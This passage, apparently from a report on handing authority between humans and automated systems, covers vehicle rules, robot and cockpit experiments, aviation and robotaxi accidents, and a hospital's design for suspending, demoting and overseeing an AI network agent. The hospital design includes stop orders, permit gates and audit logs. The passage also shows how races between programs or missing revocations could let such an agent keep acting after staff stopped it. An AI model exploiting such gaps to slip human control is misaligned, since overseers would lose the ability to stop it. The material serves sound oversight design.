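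The forum has voted for the text, but as of October 2026 it is not yet in force anywhere as a UN regulation. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) still called it draft Regulation No. [185]. Under the 1958 treaty on vehicle rules, the draft will be adopted as a regulation unless more than one-fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months of the notice, a period that ends around 30 January 2027. The regulation would enter into force on the day of its adoption, but at that point it would not bind countries that had objected or had given notice that they wouldn't apply it from that date.

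### Deadlocks over who decides

In a badly designed handover, two controllers may each wait for the other or block each other's work. Markaj, Jobs and Gehlhoff (2026), in *World-Model-Aware Responsibility Allocation in Heterogeneous Logistics Systems*, study this problem in warehouses and freight terminals, where a central control system directs self-driving vehicles. Control passes between two pieces of software rather than to a human, but their three types of deadlock apply to people as well:

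- *No authority assigned.* No rule in force settles who decides, so each side acts on its own information. The remedy is for both to stop and call for help before either commits itself.
- *Authority in transit.* The control system has sent a message that gives the vehicle authority, but the vehicle has not yet accepted. Nobody makes decisions in between. The remedy is an acknowledgement.
- *Authority held on conflicting models of the world.* The controllers have authority, but their information conflicts. The remedy is to reconcile the information, and the vehicle's sensors take precedence when it is close to the object in question.

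Regulation No. 157 avoids a deadlock during the handover because the system keeps driving during the transition demand. If the system switched off when it issued the demand, the car would have no controller for the next 361 metres.

Markaj and colleagues simulated two vehicles heading for the same transfer point, where they exchange loads. The control system had recorded the point as ready, but its machinery was still moving. Under the usual fixed arrangement, both vehicles acted on the outdated record and were deadlocked after 12 seconds. Under the new scheme, the first vehicle came close enough at 7 seconds to receive authority. Its sensors detected the point's true state, the control system corrected its record and held the second vehicle back, and both vehicles completed their transfers.

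This is one scenario with two vehicles and thresholds that the researchers set by hand. The vehicle also clearly had better information, because only the vehicle, not the control system, could sense the point directly. When a human and a machine disagree, though, each may have information that the other lacks.

### An operator who missed the alarms

An experiment at ISAE, the French aeronautics and space institute, produced this kind of conflict. *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems* (Tessier and Dehais, 2012) describes a ground robot that searched for targets while a remote operator supervised it. When the robot found a target, the operator took manual control and used a panoramic video display to identify it. An eye-tracker recorded where the operator looked.

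While the operator was steering, the experimenter triggered a battery failure, and the robot began driving back to base by itself. On the operator's screen, the battery icon went from green to orange, the control mode blinked twice as it changed from "manual" to "supervised", and "Back to base" appeared in green.

Nine of the 13 participants missed all of this and kept trying to identify the target while the robot was trying to return home. Tessier and Dehais call this *attentional tunnelling*, in which a person concentrates so hard on one task that they miss information about everything else.

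A controller may have access to a resource, the power to take it from another controller (pre-emptability), or a guarantee that nobody can take it away. In this conflict, the operator and the robot both had pre-emptability over the steering, so each could keep taking control from the other. The same scheme can be written as a Petri net, a diagram that software can check for such conflicts. Giving one side priority would have settled who was steering, but the operator would still not have known why the robot was turning round.

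A second experiment, with 11 participants, changed how the operator learned of the failure. The interface replaced the video for four seconds with the message "Battery failure, robot returning to base". Nine participants immediately gave control back to the robot. The other two said they had understood but thought there was enough time to finish before the battery ran out. The message had therefore worked for them too, but they disagreed with the robot's decision.

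The samples were so small that nine out of 13 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 40% to 90%. The two experiments used separate groups, and one reported whether people saw the alarms while the other reported whether they gave up control, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. Each experiment staged only one kind of failure, when the operator was busiest. Still, they show that an alarm somewhere on the screen is weak evidence that the operator knows about a transition.

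They also support the UN rule that requires the vehicle's screens to go blank during a transition demand. Like the four-second message, blanking the screens removes what the person is looking at instead of adding another signal beside it. The rule does not cover the driver's own phone.

The operator did not have to acknowledge the robot's transition. A robot with a failing battery can reasonably act without the operator's consent, because it stops working once the battery dies. But the interface could still have repeated its message until the operator acknowledged the change.

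### The chance that someone can step in

An organization can measure in advance how likely a handover is to work. *SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026) proposes a way to do this for AI agents that defend computer networks. The name comes from the operational design domain, which for a driverless car means the conditions in which it may drive. For a network agent, it covers which systems the agent may act on, when, with what data and by what means.

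SecODD has four control states. In Advisory, s₀, a human approves each proposal. In Reversible Automated, s₁, the agent takes actions that staff can undo within a set time. In High-Impact Automated, s₂, it takes serious actions with permission given in advance and a review afterwards. In Halt, s₃, the agent is suspended and has minimal authority. The *intervention probability* for state sᵢ at time t is

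P_int(sᵢ, t) = Pr[qualified override within τ_O | sᵢ, t]

where τ_O is the time allowed for an override. In words, it is the chance that someone with the right skills and permissions can stop or reverse the agent's action before the limit expires. Kang and colleagues would estimate it from logs of past acknowledgements, the availability of the override channel and records of who is on call.

Suppose the hospital allows five minutes and runs 40 unannounced drills at night. Nobody answers in eight of them. In the other 32, a qualified engineer overrides the agent within five minutes 31 times and takes longer once:

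P_int = 31 / 40 ≈ 0.78

Engineers succeed in 38 of 40 daytime drills, so their estimated probability of success by day is 0.95. Forty drills give only a rough estimate, and the true probability at night could be between about 62% and 88%.

The hospital has to count unanswered drills as late, because they are the ones it most needs to know about. In Kang and colleagues' audit, human oversight passes if the 95th percentile of override time is within the limit and high-impact actions have two approvals. If the log contains only overrides that took place, 31 of 32 (97%) were in time and the night shift passes the timing test. If the eight unanswered drills count as late, only 31 of 40 (78%) were in time and it fails.

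Staff rosters can also make the figure look too good. In the first ISAE experiment, all 13 operators were at the robot's controls, yet nine missed the alarms. Drills should therefore test whether people notice a problem while busy with something else, as well as whether they answer the phone.

Kang and colleagues then use the probability to assess the accountability of the organization that runs the agent:

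L = α × [action outside the permitted domain] + β × (1 − P_int) + γ × [due-care conditions broken]

Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false, and policymakers choose the weights. If β is 1, the middle term adds 0.05 by day and 0.22 at night, so an organization that lets an agent act while nobody can stop it carries more of the accountability. The score is meant to structure an investigation rather than calculate damages.

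An action can be unacceptable even when human intervention is likely. In one of the paper's scenarios, an agent detects mass renaming of files, treats it as ransomware and isolates a server, which takes down a customer-facing service. The renaming was part of an approved migration. The action passes the human-oversight check because staff could have overridden the agent in time, but it fails the domain check because nobody had told the system about the migration. Kang and colleagues analyzed this as a hypothetical case and collected no data from a real security team.

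The hospital could use P_int as a guard and require at least 0.9 before its agent may act alone. The agent would then qualify by day but not at night. The more practical option is to leave it in Act alone but, at night, permit only changes that the network controller can reverse and whose interruption would not harm a patient. Other changes wait until morning, or the duty engineer makes them by hand. Demoting the agent every evening would not work, because it needs 30 clean days in Act with approval before it can act alone again. Sending every night-time change to staff for approval would also bring back the problem of unread approvals.

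## Checking the table and recording each transition

The hospital lists the triggers, responsible parties and operational effects of its transitions in three separate tables. Before joining the tables, it should find out what its software will do in cases that no row covers.

The five original rows have five triggers and the agent has four authority states, which makes 20 combinations:

| Event | Advise | Act with approval | Act alone | Suspended |
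|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted test report | → Act with approval | ignored | ignored | refused |
| 30 days without a reversed change | refused | → Act alone | ignored | refused |
| Error rate above 2% | ignored | ignored | → Act with approval | ignored |
| Stop order or lost monitoring | → Suspended | → Suspended | → Suspended | ignored |
| Completed incident review | ignored | ignored | ignored | → Advise |

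Seven cells hold transitions, so the hospital has to decide what happens in the other 13. "Refused" means that someone has asked for more authority than the agent may receive from its current state. For example, a request to move the agent straight from Advise to Act alone is refused, even if a team leader argues that staff haven't reversed any of its recommendations for a month. "Ignored" means that the event calls for no change of state.

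Under W3C's rules, software would silently discard all 13 events. This does little harm if the event is a test report for an agent that is already acting alone, but more if it is a second stop order for an agent already in Suspended. The second order doesn't change the agent's state, but the engineer who sent it needs to know that, and the people reviewing the incident need the engineer's reason. Otherwise the agent could return after they have dealt with only one of two faults.

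The hospital later added a sixth row, from Act with approval to Advise. Its trigger is a change to the agent's model, prompts or tools, or a ruling that staff must make every change themselves. The software can ignore this event in Advise and Suspended, but the lack of a row for it in Act alone is a mistake. If the supplier updates the model while the agent is acting alone, an untested model keeps the highest authority the hospital grants. Adding a row from Act alone to Advise fixes this, and the grid then has 24 cells, nine with transitions.

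### A stop order and an error alarm together

Suppose the error rate passes 2% just as a duty engineer orders the agent to stop. Each event matches a row for the Act alone state. The error rate moves the agent to Act with approval and the stop order moves it to Suspended, but the hospital hasn't specified which takes priority.

If the software handles one event at a time, the agent ends up in "Suspended" either way. But the error monitor and the stop button may be separate programs, each of which reads the current state and writes a new one. Their four steps can happen in six orders. In two of these, both programs read "Act alone", the stop program writes "Suspended", and the monitor then overwrites it with "Act with approval". The monitor's row also issues a new credential, so the agent can work again moments after the engineer stopped it.

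The hospital can give priority to the event that leaves the agent with the least authority. It can also require each program to check, when it writes, that the state hasn't changed since the program last read it. The stop program must be exempt from this check and overwrite whatever state it finds. Otherwise the check would create a new fault. In two of the other orderings, the monitor writes first, so the stop program would find a changed state and exit without writing.

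### An absent signer

The agent can leave Suspended only if the head of network security and the clinical safety officer both sign. If the safety officer resigns, the agent cannot return until someone fills the post. Deputies could take over the decision after 24 hours, but the hospital never listed them in the table row. The corrected row lists a separate deputy for each signer. If a role has neither a holder nor a deputy, the chief executive must appoint someone, and the agent stays suspended in the meantime.

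The completed table is as follows:

| Transition | Trigger | Guard | Who authorizes it and who answers | Main operational effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise → Act with approval | accepted test report | report covers the model, prompts and tools now running | the head does both | issue a credential that requires a person's approval |
| Act with approval → Act alone | 30 days without a reversed change | at least 150 changes, same model throughout, random sample checked | the head does both | issue a short-lived credential; at night, it covers only reversible changes whose interruption would not harm a patient |
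| Act alone → Act with approval | error rate above 2% in an hour | at least 50 changes; in a quiet hour, count back to the last 50 | the head, by a standing rule; the head answers | replace the credential; queued changes wait for approval |
| Act with approval or Act alone → Advise | change to the agent, or a ruling that staff must make every change | running version differs from the tested one, or the ruling is genuine | the head, directly or by a standing rule; the head answers | keep read access only; an engineer deals with half-applied changes |
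| any other state → Suspended | stop order or lost monitoring | proof of identity, or three missed signals | any duty engineer, or the head by a standing rule; whoever authorized it answers | revoke all credentials; cancel the queue; the network controller deals with half-applied changes |
| Suspended → Advise | completed incident review | cause on record, monitoring restored | the head and the safety officer, or their separate deputies after 24 hours; both signers answer | issue a new read-only credential; start with an empty queue |

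### Five properties to check

A person can read 24 cells in a few minutes, but the guards and the timing of events add many more cases. The hospital should check five properties across all of them:

- *One outcome per case.* Each combination of state, event and guard result leads to exactly one outcome.
- *No unlisted move.* The state changes only along one of the nine arrows.
- *Every state is reachable.* If the agent can never enter a state, someone has probably written a guard that nothing can satisfy.
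- *A way out of every temporary state.* Some possible sequence of events leads from Suspended to Advise.
- *No expansion without its authorizer.* The agent gains authority only if the right people have approved the transition.

*Model checking* is an automatic search for violations of such properties. The software tries every possible event from the starting state, then from each new state it reaches, until it finds no more new states. If it finds a violation, it prints the sequence of events that led to it.

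For the hospital, five yes-or-no conditions might be whether the test report is current, the agent has a clean month, the monitoring works, the head is available and the safety officer is available. With the four authority states, these give 4 × 2⁵ = 128 combinations. A computer can easily check that many, although modelling each program's separate reads and writes would add more.

The result depends on what the hospital puts into the model. If the model assumes that an absent safety officer always returns, the search finds a way out of Suspended and misses the fault. The search also misses the identity administrator who can reset both signers' logins, unless the hospital includes those resets as events.

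### A climb that nothing would stop

Model checking can also find cases in which users misunderstand what a system is doing. In one form of this, which pilots call *mode confusion*, the automation is in a different mode from the one the pilot believes it is in. *An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions* (Rushby, Crow and Palmer, 1999) explains how to describe both the automation and the pilot's mental model of it as finite-state machines and then compare them.

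Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, applied model checking to an incident from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in simulated DC-9 and MD-88 aircraft. One crew had clearance to climb to 5,000 feet and stay there. The captain set that altitude, which armed the autopilot's "capture" function to end the climb there.

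Shortly after the aircraft passed 4,000 feet, the autopilot switched by itself to a mode for levelling off smoothly, which also disarmed the capture. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the climb rate, which put the autopilot back into an ordinary climb. The aircraft would no longer level off at 5,000 feet on its own. The only sign that the capture was disarmed was that the letters "ALT" had disappeared from a small window. The captain noticed the problem as the aircraft passed 5,000 feet, and it levelled off at about 5,500.

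Rushby's model leaves out height, speed and almost everything else. It records which of four modes controls the climb, whether the capture is armed, and whether the pilot expects the climb to stop, which makes only 16 combinations. The pilot's expectation should satisfy an *invariant*, a condition that must hold in every reachable state:

pilot expects a limit = (capture armed OR autopilot levelling off)

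Three events are enough to break it:

| Event | Autopilot mode | Capture armed? | Pilot expects a limit? | Invariant holds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | ordinary climb | no | no | yes |
| pilot arms the capture | ordinary climb | yes | yes | yes |
| aircraft nears the chosen altitude | levelling off | no | yes | yes |
| pilot adjusts the climb rate | ordinary climb | no | yes | no |

A test crew would discover this only if they adjusted the climb rate during the brief levelling-off period. Rushby used Murφ, a Stanford University program that searches every reachable state, so finding the problem did not depend on timing. He argues, citing experience in hardware and protocol design, that a complete search of a simplified model usually finds more problems than partial tests of the real system.

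The model allows impossible sequences, such as reaching an altitude before approaching it. These may produce false alarms, but they can't make the check miss a violation of an invariant, because the check also covers every realistic sequence. However, the model may not match the real autopilot. Rushby wrote that he did not know whether it did, since his purpose was to explain the method.

The hospital could model the staff's beliefs in the same way. Suppose staff believe the agent has stopped as soon as an engineer presses the stop button. The invariant is that no firewall accepts the agent's credential while staff believe the agent has stopped. It fails if one firewall misses the revocation message. The dashboard's "Suspending" label prevents staff from believing too early that the agent has stopped, if they understand the label.

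### Dead transitions

A Petri net is a diagram in which tokens move between places. A transition can fire only if each of its input places holds a token. It then removes those tokens and puts new ones in its output places. The agent's return from Suspended needs one token for the suspended agent and one for each of the two signatures. If the safety officer has left and has no deputy, the token for that officer's signature never arrives. The transition is then *dead*, meaning it can never fire.

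A dead transition can also show that a person's knowledge of a machine's state is out of date. In *Petri net-based modelling of human–automation conflicts in aviation*, Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais (2014) use one token for the autopilot's state and another for the pilot's knowledge of that state. If the pilot changes the mode, or notices the autopilot changing it, both tokens move. If the autopilot changes the mode and the pilot doesn't notice, only the autopilot's token moves, and any later transition that needs both tokens in the old state is dead. The method assumes that pilots understand the autopilot's logic and that their only possible error is missing a change, so the analyst doesn't have to guess at a faulty mental model. In *What the heck is it doing?*, Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais modelled two real conflicts, which also appeared as deadlocks.

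The 2014 study analysed an autopilot of the researchers' own design and found three hidden changes of this kind. The researchers then staged all three for 10 pilots in a flight simulator:

| Hidden change | Information for the pilot | Result |
|---|---|---|
| in level flight near maximum speed, the autopilot starts to climb | the vertical speed appears in red | eight didn't notice, which led to a potential collision with another aircraft |
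| above maximum speed, the autopilot disconnects | the display changes, but the overspeed alarm suppresses the disconnection alarm | all noticed a problem; three handled it incorrectly |
| in a descent near maximum speed, the autopilot levels off | a message appears on the display | all noticed; only one claimed to understand the autopilot's behaviour |

The net identified all three as possible conflicts but could not predict how differently the pilots would react. The experiment was also small and concentrated on transitions the net had already identified, so it provides little evidence about problems the net might miss.

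The same method could help detect conflicts while a system is running. Tessier and Dehais propose treating a deadlock in the net as a sign of conflict, alongside measurements of the operator's behaviour, such as gaze direction. The machine could then change the display or transfer authority before the conflict gets worse.

### What a proof leaves open

The hospital's table would still satisfy all five properties if someone had typed 20% instead of 2% as the error limit, because the arrows would be the same. Similarly, a check of Ericsson's trust scheme could prove that no tool moves directly from Trusted to Revoked, but an operator needs that move when an attacker takes over a Trusted tool.

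A proof also assumes that the events in the model match what happens in the system. If the error monitor loses half the reports, the software may apply the rule correctly to the wrong number.

The running software may also differ from the table. A programmer might reverse a comparison or leave out a guard, and a later update might add a shortcut. The hospital can put a test copy of the software into each state, send it each of the six events and compare the 24 results with the grid. It should repeat this with different guard values and after every update. Agbedo and Qu call their procedure "machine-verifiable" because software can check the conditions and evidence for each transition, but they don't claim to have proved the whole system correct.

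### No permit, no action

Checking actions before they run can catch some departures from the table. *Faramesh* proposes that every action with outside effects first needs a recorded decision of Permit, Defer or Deny. A permitted action comes with a signed permit that contains a *hash*, a short digital fingerprint of the action. If the agent changes the action, the fingerprint no longer matches. The tool that carries out the action must refuse it without a valid permit. If the decision service crashes, times out or has no policy to apply, the default is denial.

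The hospital could use this rule for promotions and the agent's network changes, but it should not use the rule for stop orders. If an engineer needed a permit to stop the agent and the permit service crashed, the agent would keep running with any credentials or permits it still held.

The evidence in *Faramesh* comes from tests its developer ran on one workstation. The prototype denied or deferred every action in 200 trials with a timeout or an active kill switch, and all 10,000 attempts to call a tool directly without a permit failed. Half of all decisions took 2.24 milliseconds or less, a negligible delay for an agent that makes one change a minute.

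In normal operation, the paper reports "coverage" of 0.9993, which is hard to reconcile with its other results. By the paper's own definition, about seven in every 10,000 attempts led to an execution without a valid permit. The paper attributes the gap to faults and malformed requests introduced deliberately in the test, but under the rule those requests should not have run either.

The rule also depends on the tools that enforce it. *Faramesh* assumes these tools follow its decisions and does not protect against misuse by people with privileged access.

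### Held or rejected

Defer and Deny both prevent an action, but they call for different responses. A deferred request lacks something, such as a person's approval, while a denied request must not go ahead. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents*, give a more exact rule for agents that change engineering designs. They keep two lists for each decision:

- V\* contains confirmed violations of the requirements.
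- U\* contains required facts that are still unknown.

If V\* contains anything, the system rejects the request. If V\* is empty but U\* is not, it holds the request. It accepts only if both lists are empty and it can establish that it has completed every required check. Without this last requirement, a system that checked nothing would find no violations and approve everything.

Applied to the hospital agent's promotion to Act alone, the rule works like this:

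| Finding | Decision | What has to happen next |
|---|---|---|
| staff haven't checked the random sample | held | check the sample |
| staff reversed four changes this month | rejected | the agent must complete a new clean month |
| both of the above | rejected | the agent must complete a new clean month, and staff must check a sample |
| nobody knows which version of the guard applies | held | settle which requirements apply |

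Zabolotnii's gates, which block an action if a check fails or gives an unknown result, would also stop all four requests. The difference between a rejection and a hold matters after the requests are stopped. If the hospital records a missing check as a rejection, the agent appears to have failed a check that nobody ran. If it records the reversed changes as a hold, a team leader may think more paperwork will solve the problem.

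The list of required checks has to exist before the decision. Wang and colleagues propose linking each requirement to a specific check and to the facts that check needs. If a design requires both a certain channel width and a certain hole diameter, a program that measures only the width can't verify the diameter, so the diameter goes into U\* and the request has to wait. The review then covers every written requirement, though the requirements may omit something important.

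Wang and colleagues' prototypes show why this is harder in practice than in theory. The prototypes committed no hazardous change in 29 test cases, but the researchers describe this as conformity with a fixed set of cases, not a probability of safety. Other tests exposed missing mandatory checks and software that discarded a known violation when passing information between components.

### What each record contains

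Agbedo and Qu use a record with seven fields. Two invented examples from the hospital show how it works for a completed transition and a refusal:

| Field | Completed transition | Refused request |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 02:14:07 | 02:31:40 |
| Actor | error monitor | team leader's login |
| Policy identifier | demotion rule, version 3 | transition table, version 8 |
| State before | Act alone | Suspended |
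| State after | Act with approval | Suspended |
| Pointer to evidence | error log for the past hour | copy of the request |
| Outcome | completed | refused: no direct move to Act alone |

The actor field alone doesn't identify the responsible party. The monitor made the first change, but the head of network security is responsible for it. An investigator can learn this from the policy identifier only if the hospital keeps old versions of its rules and a list of their owners. Adding the responsible party's name to the record is simpler. For requests that the software holds, the record should also list the missing facts.

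Each record in *Faramesh* contains a sequence number, hashes of the proposed action and the system's state, the policy version, the decision, the time and a hash of the previous record, which links the records into a chain. If someone deletes record 17, the hash in record 18 no longer matches the record before it. A person who controls the whole log could still rebuild the chain from that point, so the hospital should regularly send the latest hash to someone outside the network department.

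The hospital could also use these records to test a new policy on last month's requests without carrying them out again. It would need to keep the original requests and system data, since nobody can reconstruct them from a hash. The records show only what the control service decided, so the hospital has to compare them with the firewall's log to find out whether the firewall carried out the decisions.

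### The ZTGuard study

Agbedo and Qu used the ZTGuard software to compare their state machine with a scripted operator's procedure. They ran each of the 36 scenarios once with each method, using the same starting state, network data, AI recommendation and scheduled faults both times.

The scenarios consisted of 14 ordinary transitions, 10 guard failures, eight rollbacks to an earlier state and four tests of whether separate security products ended up in the same state. The data for 22 scenarios came from public datasets of network intrusions, and the researchers invented the data for the rest. The AI recommendations were fixed inputs, so the study did not test an AI model.

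The main result was a "Control" score from 0 to 1, which is the average of four components:

| Component | Scripted operator | State machine | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traceability: the log shows how the state changed | 0.472 | 0.972 | 0.500 |
| Accountability: the log includes an actor and evidence | 0.694 | 0.972 | 0.278 |
| Completeness: the seven fields are present | 0.797 | 0.972 | 0.175 |
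| Rollback: any required return finishes within 60 seconds | 0.917 | 0.972 | 0.056 |
| **Control** | **0.720** | **0.972** | **0.252** |

The state machine scored higher in 26 of the 36 pairs, tied in nine and scored lower in one. About 94% of the difference in Control comes from the three components that measure record-keeping. These components overlap, since one missing record can reduce all three to zero. The study therefore provides much stronger evidence that a state machine can improve the log than that it makes transitions safer.

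In scenario S-024, the only one in which the scripted operator scored higher, someone without authentication tried to move the system from Alert to Enforce. The state machine correctly rejected the request before anything changed, but it kept no record of the attempt. It scored zero on all three record-keeping components and one on rollback, for a Control score of 0.25, compared with 0.714 for the operator's procedure.

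The hospital's software should record every attempt, including those it refuses, because an unrecorded refusal could hide an intruder who tries one stolen login after another. It should save the record outside the agent's reach, because ZTGuard kept its log in memory and the study did not test whether the log would survive a crash. If the log is unavailable, the software should refuse to expand the agent's authority but still carry out a stop order, which it can record later.

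In scenario S-036, the researchers deliberately slowed the simulated connection to a security product, and both procedures missed the 60-second limit for returning to the earlier state. The scripted operator's rollback took about 144 seconds and the state machine's about 121. Even with a correct rule, a slow external system may not restore its settings in time. The hospital's software should page an engineer when a rollback passes its limit and keep showing which firewalls haven't confirmed the change.

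Only four scenarios per procedure produced rollback times. The state machine succeeded within the limit in three and the scripted operator in one. The operator's median time was 21 seconds, so at least three of its four recorded times were below 60 seconds. Two of its failures must therefore have had a cause other than slowness. They may be the two runs in which the operator's procedure left the security products in different states.

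The scripted operators followed cautious, hasty or ordinary profiles, and real staff might keep better records or make mistakes that the scripts did not include. The security products were simulated, so the results don't show how ZTGuard would handle the delays and failures of real ones. The researchers also chose the scenarios themselves. Their statistical test found a clear difference (p < .001), but a security team can't tell from this result how much its own records would improve.

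The different scoring rules may also account for part of the gap. For accountability, the state machine's last record had to include an actor and evidence, while any entry in the operator's log could count. For completeness, the researchers scored the state machine's last record but averaged the scores of all the operator's entries. They later tried two separate changes to the state machine's traceability scoring, removing one requirement and applying the operator's rule, and neither affected any result. They did not match the rules for the other components.

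## Accidents in which a transition was unclear

In each of the five accidents below, authority may have changed in a way that the people or software misread or could not handle in time. Two involved airliners, two driverless cars, and one a missile defence system. Each illustrates a problem with a different part of a transition: the trigger, the guard, the responsible party, the operational effect, or the person whose approval the system was waiting for. A better transition table would have helped in some of these accidents, but in others the crew or the software needed better instruments, training or staffing much more than a better rule.

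### Accidental trigger: China Airlines 140

On 26 April 1994, a China Airlines Airbus A300 carrying 271 people was approaching Nagoya, Japan. The first officer was flying by hand while the captain supervised. A pilot abandons a landing in this aircraft by using the "GO lever", which starts a go-around, in which the engines speed up and the guidance system directs the aircraft into a climb. The lever sits below the thrust lever's knob and moves in the same direction as the thrust lever when a pilot reduces power. The first officer triggered it by accident at about 1,070 feet, according to the official Japanese inquiry, the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996).

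The pilots still wanted to land. The aircraft crashed 100 seconds later and 264 people died.

| Seconds | Event | What was setting the aircraft's pitch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | first officer triggers the GO lever | first officer |
| 13 | someone engages both autopilots, which adopt go-around mode | first officer pushes the nose down, autopilots raise it |
| 31 | the tail's stabilizer is close to its nose-up limit | the same |
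| 44 | first officer disconnects the autopilots, but the stabilizer stays where it is | first officer, against the stabilizer |
| 52 | an automatic protection adds power, which raises the nose further | the same |
| 58 | captain takes the controls | captain, against the stabilizer |
| 66 | captain gives up the landing and applies full thrust | the same |
| 86 | after a steep climb and a stall, the aircraft begins to dive | nobody effectively |

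The stabilizer is the small wing at the tail, and the elevators are the hinged surfaces at its rear edge. The first officer's control wheel moved the elevators, while the autopilots moved the whole stabilizer. The stabilizer, including the elevators, has about three times the area of the elevators alone, so moving it one degree had a much larger effect than moving the elevators one degree.

The captain knew the aircraft was in go-around mode and told the first officer so three times, but he also kept telling him to push the nose down. The commission gives three possible reasons. The captain may not have known the autopilots were on, or he may have thought the first officer had already cancelled go-around mode. He may also have believed, from his experience with the Boeing 747, that a pilot could overpower the autopilot. The commission could not establish which pilot had engaged the autopilots,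 since neither announced it.

Cancelling go-around mode was also harder than it looked. The crew probably used only the landing-mode button, which had no effect on its own. They first had to select two other modes, one for direction and one for pitch. In state-machine terms, the transition table had no direct row from "go-around" to "land".

A guard on the GO lever would have been risky, because a pilot who needs to abandon a landing has no time to confirm the order. The better place for a guard was the second transition, when the autopilots took over the pitch at about 1,040 feet from a first officer who was already pushing the wheel. Airbus had designed a modification that disconnected the autopilot if a pilot pushed hard enough on the wheel in go-around mode above 400 feet, but the accident aircraft didn't have it. The modification would probably have disconnected the autopilots before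 the stabilizer had moved far.

China Airlines had modified its aircraft by September 1994, and Airbus changed the modification from "recommended" to "mandatory" that December. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission listed twelve contributing factors, including an unclear manual, poor coordination between the pilots and the lack of any direct warning about the stabilizer. Better training or a better display might therefore have saved the flight too. But the modification would work even if the pilots misunderstood the mode, because it gave control to the pilot who was already trying to use it.

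The hospital can apply the same principle to its rule that a firewall accepts changes from only one login at a time. When an engineer starts to edit a firewall's rules by hand, the engineer should automatically take over from the agent on that firewall.

### Inadequate guard: Cruise in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors company. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then began to pull over with the woman underneath, dragging her 20 feet (6 metres) (Fortune, 2024). She survived with severe injuries.

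The car had no driver, so its software controlled it after the collision. The software could keep the car where it was or move it out of traffic, depending on the type of collision. It wrongly classified this one as a side impact, for which the response was to pull over. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that Exponent, an engineering consultancy hired by Cruise, found that the software had failed to detect where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her, and exactly where the car was.

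A guard that checks only the type of collision relies on sensors that the collision is likely to disrupt. A safer guard would also check whether the software has enough information to move the car. According to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*, Exponent found that the car had accurately tracked the pedestrian before the human driver hit her. The software could therefore have applied a simple rule that keeps the car still after a collision unless the software can locate everyone it was tracking nearby a few seconds earlier. Zabolotnii's gates treat unknown results in the same way.

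Such a rule would sometimes leave a car blocking traffic after a minor scrape because the software had lost track of a passer-by who walked behind a van. The rule is probably still right, since a blocked lane is easier to fix than a serious injury. Better sensing would also have prevented the dragging, but it is harder to achieve than this rule, which only requires the software to detect that it has lost track of someone.

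Cruise issued a recall on 7 November 2023. According to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, the recall covered software on 950 vehicles because they might try to pull over after a collision when they should stay still.

Another unclear transition followed, in the company's authority to operate. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. According to Cruise, the department's reasons included the company's failure to disclose, at a meeting the morning after the accident, that the car had moved forward and dragged the woman. Early messages to some regulators mentioned only that the car had stopped after hitting her. They correctly described the car's transition from driving to stationary but omitted the next one, from stationary to pulling over, which caused the dragging.

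Cruise's lawyers, Quinn Emanuel, found that staff had played or tried to play a video of the whole event at various meetings with regulators. ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision* explains that transmission problems prevented or hindered officials from seeing the pullover, and the staff did not describe it aloud. The lawyers concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead. Their independence is open to question because their clients include both Cruise and General Motors, as Smith (2024), a law professor, points out. Outside analysis has much the same basis, since Koopman (2024), an expert on autonomous vehicle safety, relies on the report that Cruise commissioned, which contains both the lawyers' and Exponent's findings.

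As a result, Cruise's chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). A better guard would have prevented the dragging, but remedying the failure to inform regulators requires a duty to report each transition separately. A company required to send one record for the stop and another for the pullover could not have complied by describing only the stop.

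### Uncertain party: Air France 447

Air France flight 447 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on 31 May 2009 with 228 people on board. A few hours later, the captain went to rest and left two copilots in charge. The one in the right seat was flying the aircraft and standing in for the captain, although his colleague in the left seat had more than twice as many flying hours.

BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigation authority, describes how an aircraft's autopilot disconnected at 2:10:05 in the morning, after ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The right-seat pilot said "I have the controls", so both pilots knew that he had taken over from the autopilot. The handover was clear, but he then raised the nose too far. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep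 an angle to provide enough lift.

A minute and a half later, at about 2:11:37, the right-seat pilot said he had no control of the plane at all. His colleague said "controls to the left" and took priority, which let his sidestick override the other pilot's. The right-seat pilot took priority back almost immediately without announcing it. The BEA could not explain why. Two minutes later, both pilots were moving their sidesticks at the same time, and the right-seat pilot told his colleague to take the controls. The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28, killing everyone on board.

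A proper handover would have required each pilot to acknowledge the change and the pilot giving up control to release the stick. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Verdict on Air France 447* argues that the pilots never clearly understood who was flying. That fairly describes the later minutes but doesn't explain the stall, since the stall warning had already sounded for 46 seconds when the left-seat pilot took priority. During his brief control, he corrected the roll to one side but didn't lower the nose. Even if his colleague had let him keep control, he might have continued to make the wrong inputs. The BEA considers that by about 2:12, only an extremely determined crew that understood the situation could perhaps have recovered.

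Several problems with instruments and training mattered more:

- The speed readings disagreed, and the cockpit showed many messages but none that identified unreliable airspeed as the problem.
- Another alarm sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the autopilot's disconnection and the continuous stall warning.
- The flight director, a pair of guidance bars on the display, reappeared and suggested raising the nose.
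- The stall warning stopped when the speed readings became invalid. When the right-seat pilot later lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again, so the correct action appeared to cause the problem.
- Both copilots had practised with unreliable airspeed in a simulator a few months earlier, but that exercise did not include the many messages they now faced.

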